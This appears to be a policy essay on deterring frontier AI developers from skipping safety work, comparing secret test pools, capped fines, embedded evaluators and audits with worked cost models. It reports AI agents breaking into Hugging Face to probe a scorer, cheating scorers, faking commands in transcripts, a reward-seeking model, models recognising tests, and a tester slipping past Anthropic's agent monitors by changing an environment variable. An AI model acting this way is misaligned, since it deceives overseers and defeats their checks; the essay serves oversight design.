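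Secrecy matters because developers can prepare cheaply for scenarios they know in advance. Suppose it costs a developer $100,000 to make its system behave well in one known scenario. If the regulator uses the same 50 scenarios every year, the developer can prepare for all of them for $5 million, far less than $200 million of safety work. If the regulator instead draws 50 at random from a pool of 5,000, preparing for 95% of the pool costs $475 million, and there is still a 92% chance that the draw includes a scenario the developer missed. The safety work is then cheaper. If preparing for one scenario also fixed many others, covering the pool would cost much less, but that preparation would in effect be safety work.

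Regulators should keep the test questions secret and the rules public. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026), a simulation of firms that adapt to regulation, recommends combining fixed thresholds with random audits, as long as the randomness only affects which firms are inspected and doesn't create secret rules. For example, a developer should know that its chatbot must not help with attacks on hospitals, but not how this will be tested. In the simulation, simply updating the rules reduced consumer harm a little, while rules designed to prevent gaming reduced it about three times as much. The simulation also suggests that firms can exploit frequent revisions if they learn how the regulator updates its rules, so a regulator that replaces its test scenarios predictably every January gains less than it expects.

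Tests have to vary in more than their wording, since a model or a developer can recognise a test from its surroundings as well as its questions. Using several independent teams helps with this as well as with blind spots. Varying the tests makes results from different years harder to compare, so a regulator can keep a small fixed set of scenarios to measure trends and base its fines on the changing ones.

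Secret tests are also harder to check for mistakes. The badly configured router and the misleading prompts in AISI's tests became known because AISI examined and published its own work. A developer facing a fine of $1.2 billion has a fair claim to see the evidence. The regulator can show the developer the scenarios its system failed, but then can't use them again, and it can publish the rest once it retires them. If the pool holds 5,000 scenarios and each test uses 50, testing 20 developers 0.42 times a year each, the frequency at the ceiling, would use up about 420 scenarios a year. The pool would last about 12 years even if the regulator never reused or replaced any of them.

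## Watching training and safety work directly

Even a regulator with a large pool of secret test scenarios has to infer how careful a developer was from how its system behaves. An inspector or outside evaluator inside the company can look directly for training or safety work that the developer skipped.

### What an observer would see

Most of the useful evidence already exists inside the company, because the staff need it to do their jobs.

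| Record | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of training runs and computing use | Whether the developer ran the safety training and tests it claims, and when | Ordinary work can carry a safety label |
| Internal test results | Flaws that the staff knew about before release | The company's tests may have the same blind spots as the regulator's |
| Incident records | Break-outs, failed safeguards, and how quickly people reacted | They contain only what somebody noticed |
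| Safety staff and budgets | How much the developer spends on the work | Spending may achieve little |
| Safety cases (written arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) | The reasoning behind a release | The company may write them after it has decided |

Some dangers never reach a tester. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose earlier in development. One of the models in that attack was an internal OpenAI model, and a tester with a customer's account can't detect problems in a model that customers can't use. Apollo sells such evaluations, but the point about internal models doesn't depend on trusting the company.

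Safeguards can also fail in ways that don't show in the product. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's review of the month, reports that on 20 September 2026 an automated kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. An observer with the incident records would see this and could ask whether anyone had ever tested the switch.

In the EU, evidence from inside the company would also help the Commission show the intent or negligence that a fine requires. An internal report that described the flaw three weeks before release would be strong evidence.

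### What a second kind of evidence adds

The economist Bengt Holmström worked out in 1979 when an employer who sees only the result of a worker's effort should also base pay on some other signal. The signal is worth using, however noisy it is, if it carries any information about effort that the result does not already contain. Write x for the result, y for the signal and e for effort. The signal is worthless only if the probabilities can be split up as

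f(x, y | e) = g(x, y) × h(x | e),

which means that once the employer knows x, the chance of seeing y is the same whether the worker tried or not.

For a regulator, x is the test result and y might be what an inspector finds in the developer's records. Suppose an inspector finds a gap in the records of 70% of developers that skipped the work, and wrongly reports a gap at 10% of careful ones. As before, the test finds 40% of flaws and wrongly flags 5% of clean systems. Suppose also that the regulator inspects whenever it tests, that the test's errors are independent of the inspector's, and that the fine is at the $1.2 billion ceiling.

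| What triggers the fine | Chance if the developer skipped the work | Chance if it did the work | Test frequency needed | Careful developer's expected bill per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A failed test | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.48 | $29 million |
| A gap in the records | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.28 | $33 million |
| Either | 0.82 | 0.145 | 0.25 | $43 million |
| Both | 0.28 | 0.005 | 0.61 | $3.6 million |

Requiring both cuts undeserved fines by seven-eighths, but the regulator has to visit more often. Accepting either one halves the number of visits but makes the system harsher on careful developers. Changing the fine or the test frequency could not have offered this choice, because what a careful developer pays depends only on the quality of the evidence.

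In Holmström's theory, the penalty should be larger the more strongly the evidence indicates low effort. A developer that skipped the work is 4.4 times as likely as one that did it to pass the test but have a gap in its records (0.42 against 0.095). It is 2.7 times as likely to fail the test but have complete records (0.12 against 0.045). On these invented numbers, the regulator should fine the gap more heavily than the failed test, whereas a regime built only on spot tests would do the reverse.

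The inspector adds little, though, if the records contain only the developer's own run of the regulator's scenarios. Holmström's result also applies to free signals and depends on the worker disliking risk. The regulator could deter a risk-neutral developer with unlimited money by raising the fine. Observation becomes worth paying for when the fine is capped or when mistaken fines do real damage.

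### Rules for the work and payment for the harm

In a 1984 article, Steven Shavell compared safety rules with payment for harm and identified four factors that decide which works better. Payment works better when companies know more than the regulator about the risks and precautions, and it is cheaper to run because nobody has to act until something goes wrong. Rules work better when a company could not pay for the harm, or when victims would probably never trace it to the company. In frontier AI, companies know more than the regulator, but the two problems with payment are also severe, so rules and payment should be used together. In a companion paper that year, Shavell showed that when a regulator with imperfect knowledge uses both, it should set the required standard lower than it would with the rule alone. For AI, this suggests that inspectors should check a short list of precautions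 that nobody seriously disputes, such as testing before internal use and keeping tamper-proof logs, and leave the rest to the threat of a fine.

Rules can also apply to the trained model, rather than to the firm's working method or the harm. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) distinguishes rules that apply before training, between training and release, and after release. A rule set before training, such as a ban on certain data, is rigid because nobody yet knows what the data contain. Punishing bad outcomes is blunt, since a lender with a sensible scoring model may still suffer many defaults in a bad year. A rule about the trained model avoids both problems because the regulator judges whether the firm's choice was reasonable given what the firm knew at the time.

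The regulator can write such a rule and save money by checking compliance only after something has gone wrong. Suppose a careful developer has a harmful incident in 2% of years and a careless one in 10%.

- If every incident brings a fine, the fine must be $2.5 billion to outweigh the $200 million saving, and the careful developer expects to pay $50 million a year for bad luck.
- If inspectors first read the records and excuse developers that seem to have done the work, with the same error rates as above, the fine must be about $2.9 billion and the careful developer's bill falls to about $6 million.

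Inspectors would visit the careful developer one year in 50. But both fines are far above the $1.2 billion ceiling, so the regulator would still need spot tests or visits for that developer in quiet years.

Gillis and colleagues have in mind credit scoring and job screening, where the regulator can examine the whole decision rule before anyone uses it. This wouldn't work for a large language model, because even if the developer handed over every parameter, nobody could tell from them how the model behaves. A middle-stage rule for AI would mostly have to govern the developer's evidence and reasoning about the model.

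Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png compared monitoring with investigation in 1992. A monitor sets its effort before it knows what anyone has done, so minor and serious violations get the same attention. An investigator responds to a known event and can work harder on a more serious one. An evaluator stationed at an AI company is a monitor, and a team sent in after a break-out is an investigator. The team costs nothing in a year without incidents, but it can act only on an event that somebody has noticed and reported. Both kinds of observer have now worked inside AI companies.

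### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving outside evaluators permanent access to AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this with "employee-like access". By early December both companies had let outsiders in, but on rather different terms.

| Evaluator | Company | What it can see | What it can publish |
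|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Internal tools roughly on a par with the company's own risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Its own assessments, which Anthropic can redact but not veto |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour, over four months | Two reports, subject to redaction |
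| Transluce | OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many transcripts, over six weeks | A report on released models only, subject to redaction |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* (2026), based on Reuters, describes the terms at Anthropic. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers and office space. The consulting company Accenture is also an evaluator there. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

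METR will also work at OpenAI. It will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which agents practise tasks and are trained by reward. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will choose its own priorities within that run.

OpenAI's arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If someone not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research's team,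 the team must bring in OpenAI before any real conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The restriction on conversations matters because documents contain only what the company thought worth writing down, and a developer that wants to hide a flaw can ask people to write less. An engineer who was overruled about a release date is often the only source for that fact. Under Apollo Research's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, the team can publish what it hears from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. The team can at least tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

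OpenAI also dismissed three employees who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and chose credible evaluators, but he concludes that it does not meet the September pledge.

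None of these evaluators works for a regulator, and no fine depends on what they find. The companies can also change their minds. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier round of reviews from which any company could have withdrawn partway, for any reason. Fladgate reports that Anthropic decided in September not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AISI for testing before release. Developers with something to hide are the most likely to withdraw access, so access they can withdraw deters very little. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but no law yet gives evaluators the right to work inside a company.

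### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

The best-documented outside investigation took place at OpenAI in the summer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three people, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, spent six days there. They read messages the agents had left for one another, analysed about 1,300 transcripts including the models' private reasoning, and interviewed nine researchers in depth. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

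They learned things that no test of a finished product could have revealed. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and looked for a way to cheat the automatic scorer. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. A regulator needs this sort of detail to tell whether the cause was a careless test set-up or a deeper fault in training.

But the team depended heavily on OpenAI for its evidence. It could ask for data but not collect it, and it had no access to the internal model mainly involved, which OpenAI said it had shut off from its own researchers as well. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the team pointed out how incomplete this set was, OpenAI invited it back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used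 the message board. The report changed substantially as a result. Another developer might have stopped at 285, and an inspector without legal powers could only have reported that the evidence was incomplete.

The agents had also looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts contained some faked commands. The cases that METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out more convincing ones. Because there was too much to read, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, even though agents running the same model had joined the attack. The investigators say they had no protection against it lying to them. An inspector of AI work therefore needs logs that the agents cannot access, and preferably an analysis tool from a different developer.

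OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, and how they reasoned and cooperated. These left out much that a regulator would want to know: how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned repairs would help. A finding of negligence would depend on those omitted points. The Decoder, reporting on METR's own proposals for such investigations, lists root causes and the adequacy of repairs among the things to examine, and says the full job could take weeks or months.

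A court can force a company to disclose information that an invited observer can only ask for. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. This is investigation in Mookherjee and Png's sense, and it will cover only incidents the state has heard of.

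### How much an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers of an audit know how far the auditor relied on the company's word.

- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best practice in the industry when they wrote, in January 2026. They recommend it as the starting point for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information, makes them rely less on the company's statements, and looks at the company as a whole as well as at single systems. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
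- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet possible, technically or organisationally. At the top level, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them in any way that mattered.

METR's access at Anthropic is probably a step towards AAL-2. The short OpenAI pilots, with their selected tests and selected models, look closer to AAL-1. Neither would detect a determined deception, and Brundage and colleagues say the same of every audit possible today. This seriously limits deterrence, because the regulator most wants to catch the developer that skips $200 million of work and fakes the records. Observation at these levels works better against neglect and against developers that would cut corners but not forge documents.

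They also recommend that audit findings expire, because a model, its filters and the way people use it can change within days. Auditors should state the conditions under which a finding holds, and the finding should lapse when those conditions change. They would combine periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as management, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automatic checks on the rest. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that carry out such assessments and would gain from a larger market for them, which makes their admission that the two upper levels are out of reach more believable.

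### Automatic monitors, bank examiners and resident inspectors

Other industries have decades of experience with direct observation, and some of it comes with good evidence.

China's air-quality figures used to pass through local officials, whose careers depended on them. From about 2012 the central government replaced hand-reported readings with automatic monitors that sent data straight to Beijing. In a 2022 paper, Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu used the exact date each city switched to make 654 separate before-and-after comparisons. Reported concentrations of coarse particles rose by 35% at once and stayed higher. The air could not have got that much worse on the day the instruments changed, so the old figures had been too low. People responded to the new figures by searching online for masks and air filters.

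The equivalent for AI would be logs of training runs, safety tests and incidents that go directly to the regulator, without the company summarizing them first. Automatic data still need protection from tampering. Officials in Xi'an were later convicted of stuffing cotton gauze into the intakes of monitoring stations, and the agents at OpenAI were trying something similar with their transcripts.

Bank supervisors visit in person, and Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners who work permanently inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The clearest evidence on inspections comes from Italy, where the central bank's choice among similar banks was close to random. Andrea Passalacqua, Paolo Angelini, Francesca Lotti and Giovanni Soggia matched the inspections to individual loans. After a visit, banks reclassified more loans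 as bad, which means they had been hiding losses. They then cut lending to weak firms and increased it to healthy ones, and the healthy firms hired and invested more.

That is encouraging for direct observation, because the inspectors were reading records that the banks had already been reporting on. But accountants agree that a loan unpaid for months is a bad loan, and inspectors reading records on a model's alignment have no such definition to apply.

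In 1983 the federal office that supervised savings banks in Texas and four neighbouring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and many of its examiners did not go with it. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found that while examinations were scarce, savings banks in the district took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and their failures cost more. The comparison is more convincing than most because the office moved for reasons unrelated to the banks' behaviour.

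American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) since the late 1970s. They work at the site every day and can walk into the control room. Since every plant has them, nobody can compare plants with and without them. Their best-known failure is the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where acid leaked for years and ate through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining, before workers found the damage in March 2002. Congress's audit office concluded in 2004 that the NRC's staff had known of several signs, including acid deposits, but had not recognised what they meant. The operator had also given the NRC incomplete and inaccurate information, and the NRC later fined it $5.45 million.

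### Visible work and useful work

A developer that knows what inspectors count will produce more of it. If a tenth of all computing must go to safety, the cheapest way to comply is to relabel ordinary training that makes a model follow instructions better as safety work. Holmström and Milgrom's problem of measured and unmeasured tasks therefore applies to inspecting the work as well as to testing. Spending and headcount are the easiest things to inspect and to inflate, so a regulator should treat a low figure as a warning and give little credit for a high one.

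An inspector can get better evidence by picking ten flaws that internal testers reported last year and asking what happened to each, who decided, and whether the release waited. To fake this evidence, a developer would have to invent decisions and get the people involved to agree on them. Checking this work also makes spot tests more useful. If a developer's records are immaculate but its system fails repeatedly, the developer is either unlucky or working on the wrong things, and the regulator can ask which.

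The harder problem is that nobody is sure what good safety work consists of. Davis-Besse's inspectors were looking at a well-understood machine and still missed the meaning of what they saw. METR's evaluators are among the most experienced there are, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, reports that much of the evidence had several plausible readings. Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it.

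A regulator can make some progress without settling the question by requiring the developer to state its claims about its system and sending observers to check them. Apollo Research's work at OpenAI takes this form, with four claims about subversion, meaning a model secretly working against its developers' controls. According to Mowshowitz, the claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. An observer could refute the third claim by finding one attempt in the internal logs, without any theory of good safety work.

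Developers will prefer claims they can meet, and California's law lets them choose such claims when they write their own frameworks. So the regulator or the observers should be able to add questions. At OpenAI in the summer, the outside team could not go beyond the seven questions it had agreed on.

### Who chooses and pays the observer

The best experiment on auditors also comes from Gujarat, the Indian state where extra inspections achieved so little. The state required large factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. In a two-year trial published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator and 473 factories. For a randomly chosen half or so of the factories, the regulator assigned the auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers re-measured a random sample of the readings,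 and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, while the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors reported many readings just below the limit. Those working under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations across the pollutants measured. The only change for them was that the regulator now received more accurate figures, as they had no new limit to meet or equipment to install.

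The trial changed payment, assignment, rechecking and bonuses together, so we can't tell which change mattered most. Particles in smoke are also easier to re-measure than the quality of a safety case. Even so, the trial is directly relevant to AI, where companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already had a joint business group, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business at a lab should evaluate it. Transluce takes no payment for its work at OpenAI, but OpenAI has to approve the staff it sends. In a stranger case, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

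Evaluators can depend on developers for access as well as money. METR says it took no money from OpenAI and raised commitments of around $71 million from other sources in six months. But in a footnote to the Hugging Face report, it says it was conscious that a damaging investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions. A legal right of entry would remove this worry, which evaluators will always have if they can enter only by invitation.

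Inspectors who share an office with the people they inspect may also become lenient. State and federal examiners alternate on a fixed schedule at American state-chartered banks, so both examine the same banks. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. The state examiners were not necessarily corrupt and may have worried more about local jobs, but a bank's rating depended on who examined it. The NRC limits each resident inspector to seven years at one site, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and on waiting periods for people who move between the assessors and the company.

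Gujarat's design could carry over to AI fairly easily. Developers would pay a levy, the regulator would assign evaluators from an approved list, and a second team would redo a random sample of the work. Changing who pays looks more practical than relying on penalties. Suppose an evaluator would lose a $5 million yearly contract by reporting a flaw, and the regulator rechecks one report in five and catches half of the false ones. To deter a false report, the penalty would have to be $50 million, which would bankrupt most evaluators. If the regulator assigns the work and the fee is fixed, the evaluator loses no money by reporting a flaw. Brundage and colleagues propose an official body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms.

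However, METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and with only three or four qualified organisations to choose from, random assignment would be fairly predictable.

### Trade secrets

The information that best explains a model's risks is often what competitors most want. In its October announcement, Anthropic said it could require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. But for METR's November assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they relied on redacted material, but outside readers largely have to trust the reasoning that connects that material to the conclusions.

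The fear of leaks is reasonable, because an evaluator working at several rival companies is an obvious target for anyone who wants all their secrets. METR has reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

But companies can keep information from the public and still share it with a regulator. Transluce's public report on OpenAI will leave out everything about unreleased models, while the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version. A law could require that the regulator get the full version too, and penalize its staff for disclosing it. The AI Act already requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, and tax and bank inspectors have long handled comparable material. Observers can also work only on the company's machines and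 take nothing away, as they do at OpenAI.

Fines make it harder to keep a company's secrets confidential, because a developer has a right to contest the evidence and courts usually sit in public. A closed hearing would protect those secrets. The public would still learn the size of the fine and the general nature of the fault, which is about as much as other developers need to know to be deterred.

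## Choosing between more tests, larger fines and direct observation

Tests and observers both raise the detection probability p, and a regulator with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on each. With the fine at its ceiling M, p has to reach c / M, where c is what the developer saves by skipping the work. The regulator then mostly needs to find the cheapest way to reach that probability.

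### A procedure, worked through

1. Set the fine near the ceiling, because raising a fine usually costs the regulator less than adding tests. Divide the developer's saving by the fine to get the detection probability to aim for. If the saving is larger than the ceiling, no fine will deter, and the regulator needs approval before release or the power to restrict the model.
2. Measure the test's sensitivity s with planted flaws, and check whether a different team finds flaws that the usual testers miss.
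3. Work out how many tests a year would reach the target, and what they would cost.
4. Compare that with the cost of observers who would reach the same target.
5. Buy the cheaper option, and a little of the other one to check it.

As with runs within a test, n independent tests all miss a flaw with probability (1 − s)ⁿ, so the regulator needs

n = ln(1 − c/M) / ln(1 − s),

rounded up. If the result is below one, a single test in some years is enough, and the frequency is c / (M × s).

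The developer with a turnover of $40 billion saves $200 million by skipping the work and faces a maximum fine of $1.2 billion, so the target probability of detection is one in six. Tests cost $10 million each in earlier examples, but a regulator that runs many tests can share scenarios and staff between them, so suppose each now costs $5 million. Suppose also that a team of observers costs $15 million a year and notices skipped work with probability 0.9.

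At a sensitivity of 0.4, one test in about 42% of years is enough, at an average cost of $2.1 million a year. At 0.1 the regulator needs two tests a year, for $10 million. At 0.02 it needs ten, for $50 million, because nine leave p at 16.62%, just under the 16.67% required. Three tests cost as much as the observers, so the observers are cheaper once the sensitivity falls below about 0.06. (Ten tests also give a careful developer ten chances of a false alarm, which is another reason to avoid them.)

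A blind spot shared by all the tests changes the answer. If a share b of flaws is out of reach of every test, and s is now the sensitivity for the remaining flaws, the number becomes

n = ln(1 − c/(M × (1 − b))) / ln(1 − s).

Suppose a test finds 10% of all flaws because it can reach only 20% of them and catches half of those. The regulator then needs three tests a year instead of two. If the test can reach only 15% of flaws, the chance of catching a flaw, p, can never rise above 0.15, and the developer skips the work however many tests it faces. Before buying more tests, the regulator therefore has to find out what share of flaws the test can reach, which is why it brings in a different team.

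With observers in place all year, a fine of about $222 million ($200 million divided by 0.9) is enough to deter. The cap of 3% of turnover allows a fine that large for companies with a turnover of at least $7.4 billion, so observation can also deter some companies that are too small to be deterred by a rare test and a capped fine. To deter the developer with a turnover of $10 billion, whose fine is capped at $300 million, the regulator would need three tests a year at a sensitivity of 0.4, which would cost the same as the observers.

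The regulator should still keep the fine well above $222 million, because the evidence on observers from AI companies is thin. If observers notice skipped work only three times in ten, a $222 million fine has an expected value of $67 million. A fine at the $1.2 billion ceiling deters companies from skipping work as long as observers notice it more than one time in six.

### What observation might cost

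The $15 million is an assumption, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) fees help estimate how many people it would pay for. The NRC charges $337 for an hour of a professional's time, including overheads, and assumes each person works 1,481 productive hours a year, according to its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). At that rate, $15 million pays for about 30 people, five times as many as METR has at Anthropic. AI specialists probably cost more than nuclear inspectors, so the real team would be smaller. The owners of each operating reactor also pay an annual fee of about $5.6 million, as PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees* reports, and the NRC bills them separately for inspections by the hour. AI developers could likewise pay such costs through a levy.

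Direct observation also burdens the developer. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) list vetting, company-managed devices, supervised workspaces and escorts, which take up the time of engineers, lawyers and managers throughout the assessment. They expect the burden to be relatively heavier for evaluators, because an organisation that places staff inside one company has fewer people left for tests elsewhere. They also argue that developers benefit, since a flaw found early costs less than an incident. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

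Testing may also be more expensive than the price of a single test suggests. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) compares audits of a model with audits of the system around it and of the company's governance. Model audits give the strongest direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Suppose a developer releases four versions a year, could save $200 million on each, and faces two tests per version. At $5 million each, the tests cost $40 million a year, but the same observers could probably follow all four versions.

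### What moves the answer

The table changes one input at a time, starting from a sensitivity of 0.1.

| Change | Tests needed per year | Cost of tests per year | Cost of observers per year | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | $10 million | $15 million | Tests |
| Saving doubles to $400 million | 4 | $20 million | $15 million | Observers |
| Saving rises to $1 billion | 18 | $90 million | $15 million | Observers |
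| Ceiling halves to $600 million | 4 | $20 million | $15 million | Observers |
| Ceiling doubles to $2.4 billion | 0.83 | $4.2 million | $15 million | Tests |
| Sensitivity rises to 0.4 | 0.42 | $2.1 million | $15 million | Tests |
| Sensitivity halves to 0.05 | 4 | $20 million | $15 million | Observers |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.02 | 10 | $50 million | $15 million | Observers |
| Observers cost half as much | 2 | $10 million | $7.5 million | Observers |
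| Observers cost twice as much | 2 | $10 million | $30 million | Tests |

For small probabilities, the number of tests n is roughly c / (M × s), so doubling the saving c, halving the ceiling M or halving the sensitivity s each roughly doubles n. The regulator can work out the ceiling from the law and the developer's accounts, but it might misjudge the saving by a factor of two or three. The sensitivity could be anywhere between 0.12 and 0.74 after a trial with ten planted flaws, and nobody has run even that trial for most dangerous abilities. So s is usually the main source of uncertainty about how many tests are needed. The exception is when a developer's saving is close to the ceiling, because the number of tests then rises very steeply.

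If the saving reaches $1.1 billion, observers alone no longer deter, since 0.9 × $1.2 billion is only $1.08 billion. Combining observers with two tests a year is enough, at a total cost of $25 million, provided that the tests fail independently of the observers. Deterrence with tests alone would require 24 tests a year.

The table also assumes permanent observers, which give the regulator far more detection than it needs when the fine is at its ceiling. The regulator could instead hold a lottery after each year ends, with a one in five or six chance of selecting that year, and send a team to review the selected year's records and interview staff. If the team still noticed skipped work nine times in ten, this would cost an average of $2.8 million a year for each developer. Detection is harder after the fact because people forget and records can disappear, but even if the team succeeds only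 half the time, reviewing one year in three is enough. That would cost an average of $5 million a year, half the cost of the two tests in the table's first row. On these figures, spot tests are the cheapest deterrent only when they are fairly sensitive.

This works only if the developer cannot know in advance which year the lottery will pick. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced visits as an option, but they recommend continuous assessment because AI companies change their systems quickly. Unlike a team that arrives the following year, a permanent team can also get a problem fixed before it does harm.

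### Using observers and tests together

Observers can tell testers where to look. In METR's first assessment at Anthropic, in March 2026, one person spent three weeks trying to get past the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. Changing a single environment variable (a setting that programs read when they run) made the company's software misclassify the agents' activity, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called this "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. An outside tester would probably never have tried it, but one who has heard about it can check every later version for the same fault. If such tips raise a test's sensitivity from 0.02 to 0.2, the regulator needs to run one test in 83% of years, instead of ten tests every year. Observers and tests together then cost about $19 million, compared with $50 million for tests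 alone.

Some warning signs appear only during training. Charnock and colleagues describe research on scheming, in which a model seems to follow instructions while secretly pursuing another goal. Signs of scheming can increase during training and then disappear from view, so a test of the released version might find nothing. Charnock and colleagues also cite a study of OpenAI's o3, which went from saying it was being tested 2% of the time to over 20% during one stage of training. An observer with access to the versions saved during training can tell the testers about such changes, so they know that a clean result from this model means less.

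Testers, in turn, check what the observers are shown, including the results of the company's own tests. Charnock and colleagues give the example of an Anthropic model nicknamed "Hacker-Opus", which sought reward at the expense of the task. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment, so an observer who had read only those results would have seen little wrong. Yet the model was strongly inclined to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

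The combination also helps against deliberate deception. Suppose a test finds 10% of flaws and, because of a blind spot, more tests find no others. The expected fine is then at most $120 million, which is too little to make the developer do the work. Suppose also that the developer could forge its records well enough to fool the observers for $100 million. Observers alone would not be enough either, because forging costs less than the work. Under both, a developer that skips the work pays $100 million for the forgery and an expected fine of $120 million. Together these exceed the cost of the work, so the developer does it. The regulator pays $20 million a year for this result.

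The regulator can plant faults to check observers as well as testers. Agarwal and colleagues cite the economist David Rahman, who showed that an employer can keep a monitor honest by occasionally arranging a violation and seeing whether the monitor reports it. An AI regulator could arrange with a developer's management to leave out a harmless but required check, without telling the observers. Suppose careful observation costs an evaluator $1 million a year more than careless observation, and the regulator plants such a gap one year in four. If careful evaluators always find the gap and careless ones never do, a bonus of more than $4 million for finding it makes the extra care worthwhile.

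The American workplace safety agency, OSHA, combines employers' annual injury reports with random checks. Under its *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025), OSHA selects workplaces for inspection if their injury rates are high, or already high and still rising. It also inspects random samples of workplaces that reported low rates, to check that the figures are reliable, and of those that sent no figures, so that employers can't avoid inspection by not reporting. Between April 2023 and December 2024, the programme led to 652 inspections, which found more violations per visit than OSHA's other planned inspections outside construction, but about as many serious ones.

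Targeting of this kind can miss dangerous sites. The Labor Department's inspector general found in *OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting Program Has Limitations on Targeting and Inspecting High-Risk Worksites* (2012) that 26% of worksites with reported severe injuries and illnesses were outside the programme. For AI, the regulator could use the incident notices that California and New York require, along with what observers learn. It would test developers with worrying reports most often and randomly select some of those that report nothing. With perhaps 20 developers, the random selection might mean two or three tests a year, but companies would know that reporting no incidents does not exempt them from testing.

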